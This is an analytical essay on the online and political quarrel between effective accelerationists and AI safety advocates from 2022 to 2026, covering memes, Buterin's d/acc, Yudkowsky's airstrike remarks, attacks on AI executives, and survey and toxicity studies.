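Anthropic's leaders answered the administration's attacks in 2026 mostly by denying that they were effective altruists. By then, people who worried about AI had faced insults from e/acc for more than three years and still disagreed about how to respond. Some wanted to ignore the movement, and others wrote long rebuttals or made memes. Vitalik Buterin looked for a position that both sides could accept.

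### Silence, essays and memes

In 2023 a user of EA's forum asked for "morally serious" critiques of e/acc. One person replied that effective altruists should mostly ignore e/acc, because its arguments were unusually bad and it had little power. Angry replies may also have helped Beff's posts spread, which was another reason not to respond. But another user pointed out that the president of Y Combinator now identified with the movement, and that undecided people would hear only one side if critics stayed silent. E/acc's best-known critics kept replying, so nobody can say whether ignoring it would have worked.

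The thread didn't produce much of a rebuttal. One answer was a list of introductory links put together in five minutes. Another linked to an essay on the "complexity of value", the idea that what people care about can't be reduced to one quantity, such as how fast the universe produces entropy. That is a good objection to Beff's physics, but it doesn't apply to supporters who just like technology. The questioner's favorite answer was a set of arguments from Dan Hendrycks's Twitter account.

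Zvi Mowshowitz wrote the long critique the questioner had wanted. He quoted e/acc's supporters at length and defended them when he thought others had been unfair. His commenters argued about whether he had understood Beff. His readers got a better account of the dispute than they could have found on Twitter, but most probably already agreed with him. Beff preferred short posts and had little reason to reply at similar length.

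The X account AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes takes its name from Yudkowsky's clumsy replacement for "AI alignment". It posts jokes, alarming clips and quotations from AI executives about the dangers of their own products. It has also helped spread the image of a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, wearing a small smiley-face mask. A Twitter user called Tetraspace drew the AI version in December 2022. The monster represents a language model, and the mask represents the training that makes it polite. The joke relies on the debatable argument that a model's good manners are weak evidence of what is going on underneath. Drawing the model as a monster also suggests that it is malicious, which isn't part of that argument.

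The shoggoth meme became famous enough for The New York Times to explain it to readers in May 2023. It is unknown whether it changed anyone's mind. An account that depends on alarming clips also has the same incentive to choose the most extreme ones as Beff had to post his most provocative thoughts.

### d/acc

At the end of November 2023, six weeks after Andreessen's manifesto, Buterin published a reply of about 10,000 words, *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023). He writes that the "d" in "d/acc" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or "differential". The last of these means that people should speed up some technologies more than others. He asks whether a technology makes it easier to attack people or to protect them. In an interview he compared open steppe, where a people must conquer or be conquered, with mountains, where neighbours can leave one another alone. Inventors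 can make the world more like the mountains, for example with vaccines that work against many viruses or software that is harder to hack.

Buterin argued that e/acc could lead to the central control it fears. As Unchained summarises the argument, many markets become natural monopolies, so a free-market race to build AI could leave one company in charge of it. Beff had assumed in his notes that competition would keep producing variety.

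The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, admired how Buterin's essay combined ideas usually treated as opposed. People in both camps found the essay basically reasonable. The sharpest objection came from a LessWrong commenter, who noticed that Buterin's examples of successful defence, such as smog, acid rain and the ozone layer, were all problems people fixed after living with them for years. If a superintelligent AI went badly wrong, there might be nobody left to fix it.

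Of the four responses, d/acc probably did the most to get the two sides reading the same thing. It also gave people a tag they could use without joining either camp. But agreeing to favour defence is easier than agreeing on what counts as defensive. A freely downloadable model that finds software flaws helps both companies that want to fix them and thieves who want to exploit them. Readers who liked Buterin's essay could still have disagreed about SB 1047 nine months later.

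### Insults from the other direction

Someone had asked for serious critiques in the forum thread, but some of those posted were fairly crude. One contributor called Beff's version of e/acc "weak and cowardly" and "definitely not masculine". The person who had asked for serious critiques agreed, and accused the movement of "fetishistic submission to AI". E/acc supporters often portrayed AI safety researchers as timid and effeminate, and these two critics used the same insult against e/acc without questioning whether masculinity was relevant.

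Critics have also called e/acc a "death cult". The insult has some basis in Beff's notes, but if Mowshowitz's estimate of 15% is even roughly right, most people who use the e/acc label don't accept a future in which AI replaces humanity. Augustus Doricko, the young e/acc supporter who makes rain, used the same phrase for the pessimistic culture he was rebelling against.

*From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail* (Tan, 2026) reports that the activist group Stop AI said its protests were meant to slow OpenAI down in its "attempted murder of everyone". This accusation goes further than mockery and resembles Andreessen's claim that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". Both treat a disagreement about risk as a crime and ignore the possibility that their opponents are trying to save lives but are mistaken.

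### What Yudkowsky wrote about airstrikes

In TIME on March 29, 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to the open letter that asked for a six-month pause, which he thought was far too little. He expected everybody on Earth to die if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under the conditions of the time. He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for militaries. He also wanted governments to limit the computing power anyone could use and track every specialised chip sold.

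He also said that if a country outside the agreement built a large computing cluster anyway, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". His opponents shortened this to "bomb the data centers", which left out the conditions and so changed the meaning considerably.

| | Yudkowsky's article | "Bomb the data centers" |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Governments that have agreed to a ban | Anyone |
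| What they attack | A cluster that breaks the ban | Any data centre |
| When | Once a ban exists and intelligence services find a violation | Perhaps now |
| What they risk | A nuclear exchange | Not mentioned |

The paraphrase is unfair in the first three rows. It is generous in the last, because what Yudkowsky wrote is more alarming than the slogan: nuclear powers should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs. He explained two days later that he meant the risk of another country retaliating, and that he opposed using nuclear weapons first.

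He was proposing force against a country that hadn't signed the treaty. Treaties normally bind only the countries that sign them, so the common defense that he was only describing how treaties work isn't quite right. He admitted that his proposal was extraordinary and cited Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent.

Some of the strongest criticism came from his own side. In the forum discussion *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a commenter was dismayed that such a prominent member of the community wanted governments to commit in advance to military strikes, even against nuclear powers. The commenter thought effective altruists should pay more attention to their own warnings against following a calculation of consequences wherever it leads.

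Yudkowsky also insulted his critics. In the article, he calls anyone who talks of arms races a fool. The next day he wrote that people who described his call for law as a call for violence were hysterical, and that this confusion "may even encourage actual terrorism". He argued that laws always rest on force, but that lawful force differs from violence by a private person. For example, he said he did not endorse shooting a city councillor for enforcing housing rules he considered wrong.

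### Toxic posts on Reddit

Quotations like these can't show which side is ruder overall. *Anti-AI in the Wild*, a November 2026 study by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, does count hostile posts, but only on Reddit. It covers 931,640 posts from 25 communities, written between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026. The researchers called 21 of the communities "polarized" because they exist to oppose AI (15), support it (four) or argue about it (two). The other four discuss AI in general, and the largest is devoted to ChatGPT.

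After removing deleted, duplicated and nearly empty posts, they used a language model to label the remaining 335,000 or so. It marked a post as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make a reader likely to leave the discussion, and chose a main target for each toxic post. Three researchers had labelled 766 posts by hand, and the model's toxicity labels matched theirs fairly well (a kappa of 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

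The model marked 30.0% of the posts in polarized communities as toxic, compared with 4.4% in the general ones. The targets differed too:

| Type of community | Toxic posts | Most common target of toxic posts |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-AI | 35.6% | People who oppose AI (67.2%) |
| Anti-AI | 29.1% | People who support AI (46.5%) |
| General | 4.4% | AI systems and companies (67.5%) |

The higher rate of rudeness among AI's supporters than among its opponents could easily be chance, because rates varied so much from one community to another. The difference between polarized and general communities is much less likely to be. In the polarized communities, which exist for the argument over AI, people mostly attacked each other, while in the general ones they mostly complained about the technology and the companies that make it.

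The study is limited evidence about the quarrel between e/acc and AI safety, most of which happened on X. Many of the Reddit communities it sampled are about AI-generated art, and r/AIDangers, the closest thing to an AI safety forum in the sample, supplied about 2% of the polarized posts. Zhang and colleagues also left out images and comments when they measured toxicity, so they would have missed most memes and pile-ons. Reddit users choose communities with their own moderators, whereas on X a stranger's quote-post can expose an AI researcher to people who despise her. The study makes it likely that hostility on X was also concentrated among people who had joined a side, but it can't show how common that hostility was or whether e/acc was more hostile than its critics.

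### Did "doomer" rhetoric incite violence?

Early on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. It set fire to the top of a gate and hurt nobody. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters soon afterwards. Prosecutors say he had hit the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), he was carrying kerosene and a document called "Your Last Warning", which advocated killing the heads of AI companies and their investors, and listed names and addresses.

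Two days later Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "the doomers" should look at what they had "helped incite", as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reported. Garry Tan called the attack "the predictable endpoint" of an ideology backed by over a billion dollars spent on persuading people that AI would kill them, and he blamed newspapers for giving it a platform.

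The courts have established little so far. Moreno-Gama faces federal charges over the explosives and a state charge of attempted murder, and has pleaded not guilty. At a hearing in July, his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time and was now being treated (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for August 19. Police had also been looking for a young woman who called his hotel to ask for a late checkout, because they thought she might have helped him (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026).

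Tan and the campaign group PauseAI disagree about how close he was to the group. Tan calls him a PauseAI member with "six community roles". PauseAI says in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that he had no role in the organisation and never came to an event. He had joined its public Discord chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages there, and the moderators warned him about one of them. Both accounts could be literally true, because Discord also uses the word "role" for a label beside a user's name, which wouldn't make him an official of the group. On many servers, people can give themselves these labels.

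Tan also accused PauseAI of deleting the man's messages. PauseAI replied that a moderator had started deleting them, as is usual when banning someone, but that colleagues stopped the deletion once they realised investigators might need the messages.

The suspect had absorbed the arguments about extinction. He wrote on the PauseAI server, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act", as quoted in eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'*. Tan reports that the suspect recommended a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But he seems to have found his model for violence in a killing that had nothing to do with AI. KRDO reports that he had discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" with the hosts of a podcast, a reference to Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the head of a health insurance company.

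"Incite" is therefore too strong a word for what Yudkowsky and most other advocates did. Under American law, speech is incitement only if it is intended to cause imminent lawbreaking and is likely to do so, and an article asking governments for a treaty falls far short of that standard. It is plausible that repeated warnings of certain death gave an unwell young man a reason to think violence was justified, but that wouldn't show that the warnings were false. An engineer's correct warning that a dam was about to fail would still be correct if someone who believed her attacked the dam's owner.

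Tan has a better case against particular sentences. He quotes "walk to the labs across the country and burn them down" from a filmed remark by a spokesperson for the Center for AI Safety. Tan presents this as something the speaker thought people should do, but "should" falls outside his quotation marks, so it isn't clear whether the speaker was urging people to do it or predicting that they would. The remark was reckless either way. Tan is less convincing when he says Yudkowsky refrains from violence only because it wouldn't work. Yudkowsky did once give a journalist that answer, but he had also said in 2023 that unlawful force harms society. He allowed that someone could make a case for John Brown, who took up arms against slavery, so his objection isn't absolute.

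### Other threats, and the replies

Tan grouped the attack on Altman's house with two other cases. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) recounts that OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices in November 2025 after callers told police that a man linked to Stop AI had threatened to buy powerful weapons and kill employees. Stop AI had found his home unlocked and empty, and it warned the AI companies' security teams itself. In a statement included in the forum post *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, the group said it knew of no specific threat but feared he might be a danger to himself or others. There is no evidence that he attacked anyone.

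In April 2026, days before the firebombing, someone shot at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor who had backed a new data centre. Gibson found a note reading "No data centers". The police named no suspect or motive. Tan had no good reason to attribute the shooting to people who fear extinction, since many residents opposed the project and people who fight data centres usually complain about electricity bills and noise.

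Other threats had different sources. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) describes a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name and allegedly threatened to skin its employees' children as punishment for a theft. *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that protesters who ransacked an AI lab in September left graffiti that read "Burn the Data Centers". The slogan sounds a lot like the paraphrase of Yudkowsky and very little like his article, which was about governments, though the protesters may not have heard of either.

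Safety groups immediately condemned the attack on Altman's house. PauseAI and Stop AI both said the suspect had never been a member (Goldman 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). PauseAI argued that peaceful groups make violence less likely because without them, frightened people act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. This is plausible, though two years on PauseAI's server evidently hadn't restrained the suspect.

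Agustín Covarrubias co-directs Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk. He didn't think it was fair to blame the AI safety community, but he accepted that people can mistake arguments about such high stakes for permission to do something extreme. He wanted the community to work actively on preventing that. It could start by not calling AI engineers murderers, even though people who sincerely expect extinction can't make that forecast sound mild.

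Enthusiasm for AI may frighten people too. Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reports the view that describing AI as inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate. E/acc's slogans described AI this way. A person who believes both that AI will ruin her life and that the engine "cannot be stopped" has less reason to try petitions. Nobody has tied any of these attacks to an e/acc slogan, though, and blaming Verdon for the firebomb would be as unfair as blaming everyone who worries about AI.

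Altman wrote on the day of the attack that "we should de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". Three months later Verdon recorded his Manifold interview at Lighthaven, the Berkeley conference venue that belongs to the organisation behind LessWrong. He called the place "AI Doomer HQ". During the visit he also called his hosts' beliefs a "mind virus", but he had chosen to come, they had let him in, and he proposed a synthesis.

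## What the cases share and how they affected the AI risk debate

Verdon and his hosts in Berkeley disagreed about almost everything to do with AI, but they could discuss it in person. Most of the dispute took place in front of strangers and went less well. The table compares the nine cases using the six comparison questions.

| Case | Who spoke, and under what name | What they said | Joke or claim | Target | Response | Documented effect |
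|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, 2022 | Verdon and friends, under pseudonyms | "Introducing effective accelerationism" | Both | EA, by parody | Bafflement, some scorn | People joined, number unknown |
| Profile tags, 2023 | Engineers and investors, many under real names | "e/acc" | A badge | Nobody directly | Rival tags, p(doom) in profiles | At least seven variants by December |
| "Decel" and "doomer" | e/acc supporters, then many others | One-word labels | Claim about character | People urging caution | Some adopt "doomer", others refuse it | Both words reach dictionaries |
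| Manifesto, 2023 | Andreessen, real name | Preventable deaths are "a form of murder" | Claim | Ideas, experts, officials | Critical essays, Buterin's d/acc | A new tag and a long debate |
| OpenAI crisis, 2023 | Beff, and others under real names | Doomers planned it | Mostly claim | Doomers and EAs as groups | Directors deny wanting a slowdown | None on the outcome |
| Unmasking, 2023 | Verdon, as Beff and as himself | Beff was "just the character" | Depends on the post | Forbes, doomers | Some opponents defend his anonymity | Startup launches early |
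| SB 1047, 2024 | Investors, founders and lobbyists, real names | Developers could go to jail | Claim | Wiener, Hendrycks, EA | Open letters, amendments | Probably softer wording |
| Official speech, 2025–26 | Sacks, Hegseth, Michael, a Pentagon account | "Americanism, not effective altruism" | Claim in meme form | Anthropic, EA | Denials, a lawsuit | None separable from the contract dispute |
| Safety advocates, 2023–26 | Yudkowsky, activists, meme accounts | AI will kill everyone, e/acc is a "death cult" | Mostly claim | AI labs, e/acc | Mockery, blame for violence | Link to violence unproven |

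### From jokes to orders

More powerful people kept making jokes when they took up the argument, but they stopped using them as an excuse. Beff, who was working at Google in 2022, could blame a character for his posts, whereas Andreessen signed his manifesto. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, went further in February 2026, when he called Dario Amodei "a liar" with a "God complex" on X, as Fortune (2026) reported. In September he dismissed Jacob Coxon's warning about extinction as "fear of data centers, fear of change", according to TNW's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026). Both remarks were clearly serious. He also told reporters that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic.

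An engineer who could lose his job needs a way to take a post back, whereas an official who wants a supplier to give in needs to be believed.

But the table compares different people, so it doesn't show anyone becoming less ironic as he gained influence. Andreessen was already a famous investor when e/acc began, and there's no sign that Michael ever wrote like Beff. Only Verdon's posts and interviews cover the whole period. He explained himself more plainly as his influence grew, but he had also lost his pseudonym, which alone could explain the change. Powerful people can also still use the excuse when they need it, as the White House did when it called its altered photograph of an arrest a meme.

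The attacks with the clearest effects contained claims that someone could check. Wiener could delete the perjury clause and Hendrycks could give up his stake in Gray Swan, but they had nothing to fix in response to an insult. But this pattern may partly reflect what gets written down, since a researcher who decides not to post leaves no record of it, unlike a legislator who amends a bill.

People who were insulted often replied by describing themselves. Amodei said he was no doomer, and Verdon called himself "just a gentle Canadian". These were natural answers to accusations about identity, but they did little to advance the argument about AI.

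### What two camps leave out

Bristow and colleagues objected to this way of arguing in 2023, writing about the dispute between researchers worried about present harms and researchers worried about extinction. They thought traditional and social media had overstated the conflict, and they feared that people who believed the two camps existed would start acting as if they belonged to one. In the September 2024 version of their paper, e/acc appears only in a list of other groups, alongside regulators, open-source developers and investors.

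One of the five remedies they suggest is to be a "surprising validator", someone who publicly says the other side is right about something. Such people make each group easier for the other to understand. The e/acc debate had a few, including Zvi Mowshowitz, who defended the movement's supporters against an unfair reading of their views, and Scott Alexander, who boycotted Forbes for revealing the identity of a man he disagreed with. Labels make this harder, because someone who has spent a year calling people decels will look foolish if he says one of them has a good point about testing.

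Many AI scientists see both high risks and high benefits in AI, a view that neither camp has a name for. They were the largest group, at 40.9%, in Bao and colleagues' survey of 2,352 AI scientists, while 20.6% were simply positive. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) describe that survey in *What are AI researchers worried about?* alongside their own, which drew 4,260 usable responses in mid-2024. Asked for the one thing that worried them most, 3% of researchers in the second survey named existential risk and 5.1% named hype.

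### One disagreement without the slogans

The camps may be a misleading guide to what people actually disagree about when they argue over AI risk. In *Why They Disagree*, first posted in December 2025 and revised in September 2026, Koçak, Puranam and Truong try to find the points of disagreement in what people said on the Lex Fridman Podcast.

1. They take the transcripts of 493 episodes, released between April 2018 and March 2026, and use language models to pull out each guest's statements about the effects of AI.
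2. The models break each argument into a conclusion and its premises, including premises the speaker relied on without stating them.
3. They label each premise as a fact about the present, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgment.
4. They pair every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one by a different speaker and look for premises that can't both be true.
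5. They separate root disagreements from those that would disappear if a root were settled.

Two models do each task independently, and a third compares their work and decides. Two human coders also checked the extracted arguments for a sample of thirty speakers.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee control of superintelligent AI, appeared in separate episodes. Twitter users would probably label them the builder and the doomer. LeCun concluded that people overstate the catastrophic risks and that engineers can manage them by improving AI gradually. He expected everyone to have an AI assistant that blocked manipulative messages from other AIs, much as spam filters block junk mail. Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He said such control would require the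 most complex software ever written to run for a century or more without a bug.

The comparison reduces their disagreement to three root questions.

| Question | Type | LeCun | Yampolskiy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI improve slowly enough for safety work to keep up? | Forecast | Yes, superintelligence will emerge gradually | Not reliably, because systems will keep improving and eventually modify themselves |
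| Could people recover from a disaster? | Cause and effect | Yes, many good AIs could contain a bad one | No, an existential disaster allows no second chance |
| Does the history of countermeasures apply? | Fact | Yes, every breakthrough has produced them | Not to a risk that nobody survives |

Four other disagreements between Yampolskiy and LeCun depend on the first question in the table. They seem to want the same outcome, since both treat human extinction as unacceptable. Calling Yampolskiy a decel or LeCun reckless would not answer any of the three questions. Evidence could at least partly answer some of them. For instance, researchers can track how quickly models improve and whether safety methods that worked on one model still work on the next.

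The other pairs look similar. Of 9,182 pairs of arguments about existential risk, the models classified 7,526 as reaching incompatible conclusions. About two-thirds of the root disagreements were over causes (40.1%) or forecasts (25.7%), and 11.1% were over value judgments. Claims about present facts made up 38.6% of what the speakers said in these arguments but only 19.0% of the root disagreements, so the speakers mostly disagreed about where things were heading.

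All of this comes from guests on one podcast, who were mostly experts and had hours to explain themselves. People who post "decel" for fun may have no premises to identify. Removing the slogans also may not lead to agreement. According to *Why They Disagree*, another project brought opposing experts together for months and also found that they differed mainly over causes and forecasts, but their views converged little.

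The e/acc founders are a partial exception, because Beff's indifference to biological life puts him at odds with his critics over values. Someone who would accept machine successors and someone who wouldn't could agree on every forecast and still want different things. Most people who used the tag probably didn't hold that view, so dividing the debate into camps placed them in a conflict over values that they had never had. Koçak and colleagues worry about the same process on a larger scale, where disputes over forecasts become conflicts of identity that evidence can no longer settle.

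### Did the style make the debate more hostile?

E/acc's combative rhetoric probably made the AI risk debate on Twitter more hostile, at least for a while. In early 2023, the site's ranked feed showed people angrier posts than a chronological feed would have, and Verdon says he wrote in whatever style got views. Hostility in the AI debate over several years is harder to measure, and the best figures come from Reddit.

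Zhang and colleagues found that the share of toxic posts in communities devoted to arguing about AI rose from 24.3% in 2023 to 30.3% in 2024, then stayed between 26.7% and 35.2% every month until June 2026. The number of posts grew far more, from 124 in January 2023 to 4,712 in January 2026. At those rates, toxic posts rose from about thirty a month to roughly 1,250 to 1,650. In March 2025, when people were using a new OpenAI image generator to turn photographs into imitation Studio Ghibli cartoons, the number of posts jumped by 141% but the toxic share hardly changed.

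So a debate can become much more hostile without anybody becoming ruder, if more people join the places where rudeness is normal. A tag that invites strangers to pick a side could have had that effect on X. This is only a guess, because hardly any of the Reddit communities are mainly about AI risk, and what happens on Reddit may not happen on X. For example, *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (2026) reports that pro-capital accounts got more amplification than pro-labour ones in posts about AI layoffs, but the result didn't hold on Reddit.

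General hostility on Reddit doesn't seem to explain the increase there. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) reports that political comments on the site became very slightly less hostile after ChatGPT's release.

A better rival explanation is that much of the hostility toward AI safety advocates never depended on e/acc. Bristow and colleagues collected the terms that critics in AI ethics had used to describe these advocates, including "fearmongering", "pseudo-religious" and "untethered from reality". Another of the terms, "wishful-worries", comes from a 2019 essay, published three years before Beff's announcement.

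Writers who hold AI safety researchers in contempt but also reject accelerationism are a useful check, since they are unlikely to have picked up that contempt from Beff. In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, Greenwood (2026) asks readers to imagine a country where drones are almost unregulated and keep falling on people's heads and hitting passenger jets. The well-paid "Drone Safety Researchers" ignore this because they are busy worrying that superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and fly drones at everybody. They also live in the same group houses and go to the same sex parties as employees of the drone companies they are supposed to restrain.

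This is ruder than most of what e/acc's supporters wrote, and funnier than nearly all of it. But Greenwood wants slow, boring rules written by experienced people in "sensible khaki pants", the opposite of what Andreessen wants. The mockery draws on the safety community's own habits, such as its Harry Potter stories and its thought experiment about a vengeful future AI, and would have been possible if Beff had never opened an account. One essay can't show how common this attitude is, but it makes it hard to blame e/acc for all the contempt that safety advocates faced by 2026. e/acc's more distinctive contribution was to make the contempt cheerful and give it a label that people could adopt.

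### Did it discourage researchers from speaking?

No one has directly measured whether AI researchers have kept quiet about risk, or why. A good study would ask them, and ideally would have started before 2022. Studies of harassment in other fields suggest that the answers would vary, since some scientists who are attacked online withdraw from public discussion while others speak out more.

The public record mostly shows people who kept talking. Helen Toner gave interviews and testified, and Hendrycks kept directing the Center for AI Safety. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with a colleague who had just resigned over the danger, and four heads of AI labs asked for a slower pace. The record would not include a doctoral student who read the replies to Toner and deleted a draft, and such a student would have much less protection than the head of a lab.

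The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues offers indirect evidence about whether AI researchers were hiding worries about extinction on X. Such worries should have been easier to express in a questionnaire, where researchers didn't face a pile-on, but only 3% put existential risk first. This suggests that most AI researchers who didn't talk about extinction had other priorities, such as malicious use (10.6%) or misinformation (8.8%).

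But a question about people's greatest worry can easily miss a serious second worry, and another 4.0% named alignment and control. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites a larger survey series in which roughly 40% of respondents put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI above 10%. The two results are compatible, because a person can think AI has a 15% chance of ending in catastrophe and still be more worried about fake news this year. O'Donovan and colleagues distrust the larger series because the group behind it focuses on existential risk, and because they think asking researchers for probabilities hides the researchers' uncertainty. Their own survey also has a weakness, since fewer than one in twelve of the people they invited took part.

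*Why do Experts Disagree* also offers an explanation for silence other than fear. It reports that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least about them were the least concerned. Their lack of concern could instead explain their lack of knowledge, since people who aren't worried have little reason to read about the subject. Either way, engineers who have never thought much about losing control of AI aren't censoring themselves when they don't mention it.

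People also had reasons besides mockery to stay quiet. Many early e/acc members used pseudonyms because they feared trouble with their employers, and someone at the same company who worried about AI had at least as much reason to be careful. Mockery plausibly silenced some people, particularly junior ones, but the evidence doesn't show how many, or whether they would have spoken if e/acc had been polite.

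### Did it change policy?

People who think so can point to a series of events. Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety on the first day of his second term. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future wouldn't be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes officials pressing Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop AI safety bills. According to a July 2025 commentary in Fortune (2025), the worldview of Andreessen's manifesto had "almost entirely displaced" the people who worked on AI ethics and safety under Biden.

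*The new ruling philosophy regarding AI* (2024), a LessWrong post, connects this outcome to e/acc. It argues that people in technology widely thought e/acc had beaten effective altruism after the OpenAI crisis, and that many of its well-known supporters then allied themselves with Trump. The post is, by its own description, more intuition than scholarship. Tech Policy Press similarly links earlier accelerationist writers, through Verdon, to the politics of Trump's second term. Both accounts show that the ideas and some of the people ended up close to power, but not that the memes caused this.

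The obvious rival explanation is money and access. AI companies had reasons to want fewer rules regardless of what anyone posted, and investors who can call the White House don't need memes to influence policy. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, notes that companies said throughout 2023 that they favoured regulation, and argues that this commitment proved fickle. A report by van Wijk and Gomes for the Dutch think tank Clingendael examines the motives of the technology figures around Trump, several of whom became deeply embedded in the government.

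Events in the spring of 2026 help to separate the two explanations. Platformer attributes the government's sudden interest in reviewing models before release to Anthropic's Mythos model, which was very good at finding ways to break into computers. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give officials early access to their models. Three years of jokes about doomers had not prevented this change, but warnings from Sacks and industry leaders with access to Trump then led him to weaken the review plan. Posting doesn't seem to have been decisive in either change.

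There is also a little evidence from local government. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compares surveys from 2022 and 2023. Republican officials were less keen on regulating AI than Democrats, but by 2023 a majority of them supported it, and the gap between the parties showed some sign of narrowing. That was the year e/acc became famous, but local officials may never have heard of it, and the surveys end before its supporters had allies in Washington.

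The best-documented effect on policy is the softer wording of SB 1047, but that was mainly due to letters in which investment firms made false or exaggerated legal claims. The memes may have helped by making those claims familiar. They may also have given officials a ready-made enemy when they needed one in 2026. A reasonable guess is that e/acc affected how politicians justified light regulation of AI more than whether they wanted it.

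### Did it make optimism respectable again?

Verdon said he wanted engineers to feel like heroes, and some evidently did. People interviewed by Asparouhova and Steinberg described relief at being able to sound hopeful, and by the end of 2023 well-known investors were expressing their optimism in their profile names. It is believable that e/acc made people in the technology industry more hopeful, but other things must have contributed. The progress movement began in 2019, and ChatGPT gave technologists an obvious reason to be excited. 404 Media points out that Andreessen's manifesto only formalised a position already popular with technology executives and posters like Beff. The boom in AI investment would probably have improved the industry's mood even without e/acc.

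Optimism may not have needed reviving among AI researchers. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. The survey was done in 2024 and has no earlier round, so it can't show whether researchers had become more hopeful. But given these results, hope is unlikely to have been a minority view that took courage to hold.

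The public is less optimistic about AI than researchers are. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their results with a 2023 survey of people in the UK, in which 28% thought the risks were greater than the benefits. More than a third didn't think AI could have a positive effect on people's lives, a view shared by fewer than 1% of researchers. A survey cited by Zhang and colleagues found that half of US adults are now more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. In a June 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll linked by Greenwood, half of Americans feared that AI could put someone in their household out of work. A Pew report that September found that views of data centres had become more negative.

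The public only partly took up the safety camp's view. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction, and reports that about 60% supported the proposed six-month pause. Many people therefore shared a concern that e/acc treated as the obsession of a sect. But a 2023 poll can't show how e/acc's later fame affected opinion, and people who say they are "somewhat concerned" when a pollster raises the subject may not worry about it much otherwise. When the British survey offered people a list of possible harms, they most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime, followed by worse customer service. Researchers chose the same top three.

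### The ARCHES warning

Two years before e/acc existed, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) listed ways in which people might become unable to discuss existential risk from AI sensibly. One was that views on the risk could become tied to political ideologies, as views on climate change had in the United States, and that this could lower the quality of discussion. ARCHES also cited research suggesting that climate scientists may understate their risk estimates to avoid seeming alarmist.

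By late 2026, AI risk had become only partly a partisan issue. The Trump administration tried hard to associate fear of AI with a movement its voters would dislike. But concern about AI still crossed party lines, as the letter from Steve Bannon and other Trump supporters showed. That could change quickly if politicians keep telling their supporters which side to take.

Two of the other warnings apply more to the people raising the alarm. If too many concerns turned out to be unreasonable, the public could learn to ignore the next one, as in the story of the boy who cried wolf. And if planning for AI risk reminded people of exciting films, they might take it less seriously than it deserved. Greenwood's dogs with thumbs are an example. One respondent to O'Donovan and colleagues complained that people talk about AI "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie". e/acc exploited a weakness that already existed.

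ARCHES doesn't list ridicule of the people who raise concerns, perhaps because few outsiders were interested enough to mock them in 2020. It does recommend checking whether expert and public opinion about AI risk agree, which O’Donovan and colleagues have begun to do. It also recommends attention to whether AI researchers "feel comfortable honestly expressing" their views, to one another and in public. After four years of insults such as "decel", "doomer" and "death cult", we still don't know whether they do.
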